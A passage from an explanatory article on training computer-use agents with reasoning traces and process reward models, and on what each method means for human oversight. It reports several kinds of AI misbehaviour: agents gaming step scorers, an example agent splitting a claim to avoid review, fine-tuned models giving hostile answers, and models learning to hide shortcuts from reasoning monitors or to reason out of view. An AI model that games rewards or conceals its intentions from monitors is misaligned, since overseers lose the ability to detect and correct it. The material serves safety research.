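| AppWorld (phone and office apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need web-style search) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

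In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to make violet paint. It reasoned at length and tried to pick up the red paint, but the action failed because paint is a liquid. The agent reasoned again and poured the red paint into a glass cup. It then added the blue paint, mixed them and finished without further reasoning.

Cutting too much reasoning can lower an agent's success rate. One version still trained the agent to skip reasoning but went back to rewarding all the reasoning in successful attempts. That agent used only 124 reasoning tokens per WebShop task, and its success rate fell to 46.0%.

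A step without reasoning may still depend on a plan the agent wrote earlier, and that plan can go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B in 75 cases where it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message implied that the file was now locked. Without new reasoning, the model moved the file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. An agent that skips reasoning therefore has to recognise when something has changed, which may be harder in unfamiliar software.

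### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Reasoning can affect an action and still omit something else that affected it. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes a model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of reasoning traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Yanda Chen and colleagues earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 using the same kinds of hint.

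These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

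The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning about what influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In 11.8%, neither did. A keyword search can't distinguish admitting that the hint was used from only referring to it, so these figures may overstate how often the reasoning discloses the hint's influence.

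None of these tests involved agents. An agent's choice can depend on many more things, such as the order of files in a window, and researchers can't easily test them all. Agents trained on reconstructed reasoning may be especially likely to leave such influences out of their written reasoning, because their training text justifies actions that someone had already taken.

Developers can also train directly for a closer link between reasoning and output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for making the model's own output easier to predict. The reward needs no human labels. The training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. But reasoning that predicts the output well can still be incomplete. For example, "The invoice is marked paid, so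 I will attach it" predicts the agent's click, even if the agent chose the invoice because it was lower in the window.

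## How are intermediate steps scored instead of copied, and do the scores carry over to new tasks?

Step scores can cover actions that nobody recorded, but they are hard to make accurate and to keep accurate while an agent trains to earn high scores.

### The origin in mathematics

In Uesato and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics, annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. Every line before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for training the process reward model. The policy wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and one was selected by majority vote, by the process reward model, or by a scorer trained only on final answers.

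| Training of the policy | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

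Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as copying did, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

The two scorers performed almost equally well. The one trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. On algebra problems from another dataset, all their models got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear difference between kinds of supervision.

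For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems. Their scorer rated a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The advantage carried over to about 230 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. The two scorers had trained on different solutions, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that kept the solutions the same.

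These scores are now obsolete because current models solve such problems without a separate scorer, but the methods became the starting point for work on agents.

### What changes when the steps are actions

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that many of an agent's actions are neither right nor wrong, whereas a line of algebra is usually one or the other. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often undo the mistake with the back button. An agent trying to post a comment may have to leave the page to log in, a necessary step that temporarily takes it further from its goal. Scores for agents therefore usually estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after a step.

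Labels are also harder to get. To judge one click in a long office task, an annotator has to know what the agent has already seen and what the software will do next. Human labelling of such long runs is prohibitively expensive, according to Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. The usual substitute is to try each step many times, but they note that this fails when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

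### Estimating a score from rollouts

Suppose the expense agent has reached the upload window in a test copy of the portal. Action A attaches the invoice and action B attaches the booking confirmation. The developer restores this state repeatedly and has the agent try to finish the claim eight times after each action. The claim passes in 6 of 8 rollouts after A and 2 of 8 after B, so the targets are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

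B scores above zero because the agent sometimes notices the error message and swaps the files, while A scores below one because the agent sometimes mistypes the bank account number later. Both scores therefore depend on the agent that finishes the task, and a more careful agent would raise them.

If $R_i$ is 1 when rollout *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the target for action *a* after history *h*, based on *n* rollouts, is

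$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

The process reward model then learns to predict this number. If its prediction is *q*, a common loss is

$$L = -\big[\hat{Q}\log q + (1-\hat{Q})\log(1-q)\big]$$

which is lowest when *q* equals the target. Once trained, the model can score new situations without any rollouts.

Eight rollouts per action give a rough estimate. If the true chances of success were 60% after A and 40% after B, B would score higher than A 14% of the time and tie with it 14% of the time. More rollouts would make the estimate more accurate, but running eight for each of two actions at 20 steps already takes 320 runs to label one trajectory.

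Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, collected targets more simply in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. The agent attempts each task many times from the beginning. The system groups attempts that reached the same history and took the same action, and averages their results. This suits a text game because exact histories recur, but they would rarely recur on a real desktop, where details such as the clock keep changing.

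### Choosing actions and training the agent

AgentPRM, a method Choudhury published in February 2025, uses the scores in two ways, one of which is to choose actions while the agent is working. The agent can propose 16 candidate actions at each turn and carry out the one with the highest score, which improves its choices without changing its weights.

The scores can also train the policy. If $Q(h,a)$ is the predicted score, the new policy π maximises

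$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{previous}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the new policy has moved from the previous one, and β sets how large the penalty for moving is. The penalty matters because the scorer was trained on the previous policy's attempts and may score very different ones incorrectly. After each round, the developer collects new attempts and trains a new scorer on them.

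Choudhury tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 134 household tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

| Training | Agent alone | Choosing among 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Before step scoring | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| One round | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The gains carried over to new rooms, although the kinds of task were the same as in training. Recorded demonstrations made training faster. When half the practice started from situations an expert had reached, success in the first round peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%.

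### Turning demonstrations into scores

Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, learns scores from demonstrations and needs no record of which attempts succeeded. The agent attempts the tasks itself, and a scorer learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It gives the probability that a step came from the expert as

$$\sigma\big(Q(h,a) - \gamma\, Q(h',a')\big)$$

Here *h′* is the history after the step, *a′* is what the current agent would do next, γ is a discount on later reward, and σ converts any number into a probability. *Q* is all the reward still to come, so the difference is the part earned by this step. If the expert and the agent often take the same step, that step appears with both labels, so the scorer learns mostly from steps where they differ.

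With 10,000 demonstrations, InversePRM solved 82.8% of tasks after one round and 86.6% after two. An agent trained to copy the same demonstrations solved 63.4%. Choudhury attributes this gap to the copying agent's inability to recover once it departed from the expert's actions, whereas InversePRM trained on the agent's own attempts. After two rounds, InversePRM solved only one more task than AgentPRM, so the demonstrations mainly saved time.

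This is promising for developers who have recordings of people's work, because it gets far more from the same demonstrations than copying does. But the expert in this experiment was another language model, and each of its actions included written reasoning, so the results don't show that recorded clicks alone would be enough. The method also needs an environment where the agent can practise, whereas Liu and colleagues' judging stage, which rewards an agent for recognising the expert's action, needs only the recordings.

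### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues published a different method under the name AgentPRM in November 2025. Their scorer estimates the probability of eventual success, which they call promise. It also learns to estimate progress, the change in promise from one step to the next. If the expense agent's promise rises from 0.50 when the upload window opens to 0.75 after it attaches the invoice, the progress is +0.25. If it attaches the confirmation instead and its promise falls to 0.25, the progress is −0.25.

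The training loss adds the error in progress to the error in promise. Suppose the scorer overestimates promise by 0.15 before the invoice is attached and underestimates it by 0.15 afterwards. Together, these modest errors turn a true gain of 0.25 into an apparent drop of 0.05. Xi, Liao and colleagues argue that a scorer trained only on promise also makes agents settle too early on actions that look safe.

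They save computation by using no extra rollouts. Each attempt's real result sets the target for its last step, and the targets for earlier steps combine that result with the scorer's own estimates for the steps in between. Labelling by rollouts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and produced slightly worse scorers. However, their version of rollout labelling gave a step a score of 1 if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded. Both actions in the expense example would score 1 under that rule, so averaging the rollouts might have narrowed the gap in scorer quality.

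They tested the scorer with beam search, which tries several next actions from each of several partial attempts and keeps the best. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with eight attempts and eight actions per attempt.

| Method | Online shop | Grid world (BabyAI) | Crafting game (TextCraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations, no scorer | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Scorer for final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
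| Scorer for promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM (promise and progress) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM had a large lead on two tasks and almost none on the third. Removing progress from its loss lowered its scores. These results come from the same three environments that supplied the training data, so they don't test transfer.

### Checking which steps changed the result

Estimated scores can be wrong, and many steps in a task hardly matter. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, therefore train only on steps where a different action turned a failure into a success:

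1. The agent attempts tasks, and the developer keeps the failed attempts.
2. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives. Claude also scores these and the agent's own action from 0 to 1.
3. If the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the step becomes a candidate.
4. The system substitutes the alternative and lets the agent finish the task. It keeps the pair of actions only if the agent now succeeds.
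5. The agent trains to prefer the successful action over its original one, using DPO.

The method avoids teaching the agent the first steps of plans it can't complete, because the agent has to finish the task itself. But it also discards some good corrections. If the agent correctly attaches the invoice instead of the confirmation but then mistypes the account number, the claim still fails, so the method discards the correction.

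Li, Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent this way, and its accuracy on 103 text questions from GAIA rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. When they instead trained on the same judge's scores at every step, without the check, accuracy reached only 38.9%. On 100 difficult search tasks, the agent scored 23% before training, 29% after training with the check and 25% after training without it. The verified pairs covered only 16% of steps.

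Each test has about 100 questions, so only the GAIA result is strong evidence for the check. The check is also imperfect because a rerun can succeed by luck, and the procedure doesn't retry the agent's original action to see whether it might also lead to success.

### Scores from a model's earlier training

Oh and colleagues score steps without training a scorer. Many developers publish versions of a model from both before and after reinforcement learning. Actions that the training made more probable presumably tended to earn reward, so the change in probability can serve as a score.

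The reasoning starts from a standard result. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy, $\pi^*$, then satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{A(h,a)/\beta}$$

where $A(h,a)$ is the advantage, or how much better action *a* is than what the policy would do on average. Rearranging gives the score, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage:

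$$A(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)}$$

If training raised the probability of attaching the invoice from 0.3 to 0.6, that action scores 0.69β. If it lowered the probability of attaching the confirmation from 0.4 to 0.2, that action scores −0.69β. The formula holds even when the software's responses are partly random.

Oh and colleagues used this score to choose among eight complete attempts at each task.

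| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B, one attempt | Gemma4-4B, best of eight by score | Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, best of eight by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 19.0% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 32.0% | 45.0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| General tool use (AgentDojo) | 48.5% | 43.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 34.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% |

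The single attempt always took the model's most probable next token, while the eight attempts chose tokens with some randomness. The score helped a lot on shopping and airline tasks, but the single attempt did better on general tool use.

The score can also predict whether an attempt will succeed. It was a better predictor than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three of four models on airline tasks, but Claude was better for three of the four on retail tasks.

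The method needs both versions of the model and access to their probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial systems. The equation also assumes that training found the best possible policy. The developer has to combine scores for thousands of tokens into one, and Oh and colleagues chose the best way to do this for each task. They report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

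How well the scores work also depends on which starting model they are based on. In a controlled test on a puzzle game, choosing attempts by scores based on the true starting policy yielded a successful attempt every time. Using a related base model instead was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random.

### Working back from a known fix

Software bugs often have a known correct fix, written by a programmer. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, Ma, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use this fix to judge the steps that lead to it. Two models first work out which facts an agent would have to discover and what it would have to produce before it could write the fix, and in what order. A typical bug has 18 of these milestones, such as finding the faulty file or reproducing the error.

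A teacher model that can't see the fix then attempts the task in short segments. Each step's score is the number of milestones it reaches divided by the number within reach at that point, so a step that reaches one of four scores 0.25. If the teacher edits the code before establishing the cause, the step scores zero. The system can rewrite one step in a segment to steer the teacher towards the next milestone, as long as the new step relies only on what the teacher has already seen. The system keeps the shortest segment with a good enough score and discards attempts whose final code fails the tests.

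The student model then copies these trajectories, so the scores determine what it learns. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the student and Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, success on SWE-bench Verified was 39.6% when the student copied the teacher's ordinary successful attempts and 50.4% when it copied these trajectories. The student also cost about 15% less to run on average because its attempts were shorter. Without the check on rewritten steps, success was 43.2%, which suggests the student had learned to jump to unsupported conclusions.

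The gain Ma and colleagues report came more from the number of trajectories than from their quality, although they attribute it to quality. When they cut their dataset to the size of the ordinary one, success was 42.4%, a gain of 2.8 points. Across four combinations of student and teacher, the equal-sized datasets raised success by 0.8 to 2.8 points, and the full datasets by 7.2 to 10.8. The ordinary method got no training data from about two thirds of the bugs because the teacher never fixed them. Guidance from the known fix produced usable trajectories for many of these bugs.

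Similarly, an expenses department's archive of approved claims shows which receipts the accountant accepted, although nobody recorded how the employees found them.

### Do the scores carry over to new tasks?

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. In a first experiment, they fine-tuned either the policy or a scorer on one kind of task and tested the result on three. The policies learned to copy an expert's written thoughts as well as its actions. The scorers chose the best of five attempts. The table shows the change in score.

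| Trained on | What they trained | Online shop | Household tasks | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Policy | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| | Scorer | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Household tasks | Policy | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| | Scorer | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Science tasks | Policy | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| | Scorer | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On tasks absent from training, fine-tuning the policy lowered performance by an average of 33 points, while training the scorer raised it by 4. Xia, Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning makes a policy more likely to produce the action words it was trained on and less likely to produce any others, whereas a scorer only has to predict a number.

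They then trained one scorer on all three kinds of task and used it to guide an unmodified Llama-3-8B on nine tasks. The average score rose from 52.7 to 61.5. Six of the nine tasks were new to the scorer, and it helped on five of those six. Success in a maze rose from 52% to 80%, but the score on a set of planning puzzles fell from 37.7 to 33.3. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge chose among five attempts, the average was 52.1, so extra attempts didn't help without a good way to choose among them.

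Small changes in wording made the fine-tuned agents fail much more often. In the household tasks, Xia, Fan and colleagues changed commands such as "clean the mug with the sink" to "clean the mug using the sink" and adjusted the instructions to match. Success fell from 61.9% to 29.1% for AgentGym and from 67.2% to 21.6% for Agent-FLAN, both fine-tuned on many tasks, including these. The unmodified model guided by the scorer stayed at 54.5%.

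Some of this robustness comes from leaving the policy unchanged. A bad scorer can at worst pick the worst of five attempts, while fine-tuning can make a policy lose the ability to issue valid commands. For the same reason, a scorer can't give the policy a skill it lacks. Fine-tuning on household tasks added 36.5 points on those tasks, compared with 7.0 for the scorer. Combining the two methods also helps on familiar tasks. A policy fine-tuned on all three kinds of task solved 71.6% of household tasks without the scorer and 94.8% with it.

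The scorer also worked with agents other than the one whose attempts it had trained on. It raised the average for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, from 62.4 to 74.9. It depended little on written reasoning. Its average was 61.5 with the agent's thoughts as input, 61.1 without them, and 58.3 without either thoughts or observations. A developer who has only action traces and a way to measure success could therefore still train a useful scorer.

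Transfer between mathematics and agent tasks looks much weaker. Xia, Fan and colleagues' scorer made little difference on mathematics problems. Oh and colleagues tested ThinkPRM, a scorer trained on multi-step reasoning, on agent tasks. With Gemma4-4B, attempts chosen by ThinkPRM's larger version succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% for an average attempt. With Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 54.9% and 54.7%. Even within mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard datasets.

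Picking the best of five complete attempts also requires a test environment, because an agent can't submit the same real expense claim five times. Choudhury avoids this problem by scoring candidate actions before carrying one out.

### When the agent learns to please the scorer

A scorer is only an approximation, and a policy trained against it tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. Choudhury observed this in a run where the scorer had learned from 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its step scores kept rising. Only measuring actual success revealed the problem, because several scorers trained on different parts of the data all gave rising scores.

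The same pattern has appeared in other projects. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of answers and earned a process reward when they resembled human critiques. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition, but this only fixes a problem they had already noticed.

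The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave up on process rewards early in the work that led to its reasoning model R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, it did so partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to give the rewards "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that this model needs repeated retraining. For R1-Zero, an earlier version, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem with a learned reward for helpfulness, where optimizing for the reward could make the model worse at complex reasoning.

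Some of these objections apply to agents more than others. Defining a step is easy, because each action and the software's response form a natural unit. Judging whether a step is correct is often harder than in mathematics, so many scorers for agents instead predict whether the agent will succeed.

Agents can still game the scores, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit this. Choudhury retrains the scorer on the agent's latest attempts, which allowed further gains in each of three rounds. DeepSeek wanted to avoid this extra work. Choudhury also tried basing half of each score on how much the action improved the prospects of an older, well-studied policy. With few rollouts, training on ordinary scores cut the success rate from 64% to 32% before it recovered, while training on the mixed scores raised it steadily to 82%.

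Another option is to use the scorer only to choose among actions, so the agent never learns to exploit it. But searching through more candidates also exposes more of the scorer's mistakes. When Xi, Liao and colleagues used a scorer for final outcomes to guide a very small model through the online shop, expanding the search from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 cut success from 18.5% to 8.0%. With their own scorer, success rose from 51.5% to 62.5%.

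Developers can also replace some of the scorer's judgements with fixed checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer reintroduces the weaknesses that rule-based rewards had removed, so it checks each step with a program instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, to label the steps a scorer learns from. On an expense form, a program could check that the amount claimed matches the attached invoice, but a check for whether the agent should have asked a colleague first would be harder to write.

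Step scores could also remove one incentive to cheat. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its own merits, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect that action's reward, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation. This argument doesn't cover scores estimated from rollouts, because those scores predict the final result. If flattering the accountant gets more claims approved, flattery will get a high score.

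## What does each method do for human oversight?

A person overseeing an agent needs to catch harmful actions and have some assurance about how the agent will act when nobody is checking. The training method affects both. In 2022, Ought made the broadest argument for supervising process on these grounds.

### Ought's argument

Ought's argument starts with tasks whose results nobody can measure in time, such as predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine or planning an institution's future. Short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a brief conversation, produce plenty of measurable results. If developers can train only on results, AI will improve fastest at the short tasks.

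Ought's alternative is to break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and have people demonstrate or judge each piece. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for example, a system could search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. People can judge each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves.

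The other half of the argument is that rewarding measured results can encourage cheating. A measured result only approximates what the developer wants, and a capable system may find it easier to raise the measurement by tampering with a sensor than by doing good work. Suppose a company reviews any expense claim above €500. An agent rewarded for approved claims could learn to split a €600 bill into two claims of €300. If people instead judge whether each step is the right thing to do, the agent has less to gain from avoiding review.

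Copying human actions can fall on the process side of Ought's spectrum, but in Ought's example a supervisor has evaluated the actions in advance with the help of AI tools. Nobody has evaluated the clicks in a log of ordinary office work. Ought also defines process-based systems as having direct supervision of reasoning steps, which a log of clicks doesn't provide. Copying actions from such a log therefore avoids rewarding a result that the agent could fake, but gives little assurance that the agent makes decisions sensibly.

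### Objections to supervising process

Ought concedes that training a whole system for its final result will almost always produce a better result. This training changes what the parts do until nobody can understand them separately. In image recognition and language processing, networks trained as a whole outperformed systems built from understandable parts.

Ought hopes that process-based systems could resist this pressure if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that made the system harder to understand. A commenter on the post asked why developers would build such a reviewer when they face strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought reuse was a better reason to keep parts separate, since a company building a robot arm could save money by combining existing vision and action networks. Another commenter replied that developers also have a commercial reason to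 care about process, because a system trained only for results may behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

In other comments on the post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, readers question whether people know the right process to teach. A fixed procedure could stop a model from finding a better one. One commenter also doubts that a complicated process is easier to check than a network trained for a known result, since software with thousands of human-written lines can also fail unexpectedly. On this view, people should use their limited supervision time to define the desired result more precisely.

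Developers have since reduced the human work by using models or rollouts to score most steps, but this weakens Ought's argument, which depends on a person understanding why each step is good.

### Copied actions, including the bad ones

An agent trained to copy human actions doesn't give an overseer stated reasons for its actions. The overseer can still watch what the agent does and compare it with what people did on similar screens, but this comparison is least useful in unfamiliar software.

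The training signal does have a safety advantage. The loss is lowest when the agent acts as the recorded people did, so training doesn't reward it for finding a new way to fool the accountant. This holds only while copying is the only training. If the developer later rewards successful claims, the agent can learn strategies that no employee used.

Copying also reproduces people's mistakes and shortcuts. If employees tick "I have read the travel policy" without opening it, the agent learns to do the same. A recording of an employee skipping a check looks the same whether the employee was lazy or a manager had waived the check.

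Bad examples can also affect behaviour far from the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The harmful answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

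When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code produced almost none of this behaviour. An action's context can therefore change what a model learns from it. But the change was in the user's request, and the assistant still wrote no reasoning, so the result doesn't show that adding a reasoning trace would have the same effect.

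Reinforcement learning can cause a similar spread. Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from real model development. Once the model learned to cheat on those tasks, its behaviour got worse on all six of their misalignment tests. In a comparison on the same tasks, the researchers discouraged the cheating.

The closest evidence on reasoning comes from *Thought Crime* (2025), in which Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behaviour with written reasoning switched off. When they switched it back on for testing, the models still behaved badly in many other situations. In some of their reasoning, the models wrote out a plan to deceive the user. In other cases they made a harmful answer sound reasonable, such as by claiming that a dangerous dose of sleeping pills was safe, and models checking this reasoning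 often missed the problem.

An agent trained on bad actions alone can therefore produce its own justifications later. None of these experiments compared models trained on the same bad actions with and without recorded reasoning, so they don't show whether the reasoning would limit how far the bad behavior spreads. An honest note that a manager had waived a check might help, but an excuse reconstructed afterward might teach the agent to make excuses.

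### What an overseer gains from written reasoning

Reasoning copying gives the overseer text to read before the agent acts. If the expense agent writes "two smaller claims will avoid the review", a person or another model can stop it before it submits anything. An overseer who saw only the clicks might think the two claims were ordinary.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces tests of how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. An overseer could usually, but not always, tell the relevant facts about leading models' behaviour from what they wrote.

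This conflicts with efforts to save computation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues removed reasoning that didn't affect the agent's later actions, but some of that text could still have been useful to an overseer.

The text is worth most when it drives the action and mentions whatever else influenced the choice. As described earlier, reasoning copying guarantees neither.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It also says the opportunity to monitor reasoning is fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

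### Penalising what the agent writes

Step scoring lets people state directly which actions they approve of. It also rewards the agent for satisfying the scorer, even when it does the work badly. This risk is greatest when the scorer judges the reasoning text, because the agent can then improve its score by changing only that text.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a task, and an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. A forbidden shortcut always passes, but the agent loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. On average, the agent receives 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for taking the shortcut and mentioning it, and 1 for taking it without mentioning it. Raising the penalty to 0.8 cuts the reward for a mentioned shortcut to 0.2, less than for an honest attempt, but the agent still receives 1 if it doesn't mention the shortcut.

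In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable agent as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating this way than by checking actions alone. The researchers then made its judgement part of the agent's training reward. A little of this training improved the agent's behaviour. With more, the agent learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions, and it still cheated at a significant rate.

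Google accidentally applied a similar penalty in a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. A penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

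| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

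Training an agent to copy reasoning doesn't directly push it to hide shortcuts, but the choice of training data can. If a developer discards attempts whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, the only shortcuts left in the data are those the reasoning doesn't mention. It would be safer to identify shortcuts from the actions and results, then remove every attempt that used one.

When training has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar tested their extra training stage, which rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, on three models. One had been trained to reason more briefly, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model gains nothing by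 convincing a monitor that its behaviour is harmless.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

An agent can also become harder to oversee even without any penalty, because it may no longer need to write its reasoning down. In its November 2026 study of how training affects monitoring, OpenAI found that better text prediction and some changes to the network's design improved a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve a model's ability to control what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

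The finding about model-generated data is a reason for caution when training agents to copy reasoning, because the reasoning text usually comes from a teacher model or a reconstruction. The finding doesn't establish that fine-tuning an agent on such text has the same effect, so developers would have to measure that separately.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. That was reassuring because such a model would have trouble keeping a bad plan out of its text. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

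Unwritten reasoning is already a concern for deployed systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This would let Astra do more computation between words.

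This makes the actions themselves more important to an overseer. If the expense agent can decide to split the claim without writing about it, the overseer has to notice the two submissions.

### Rewarding a step for how it looks in advance

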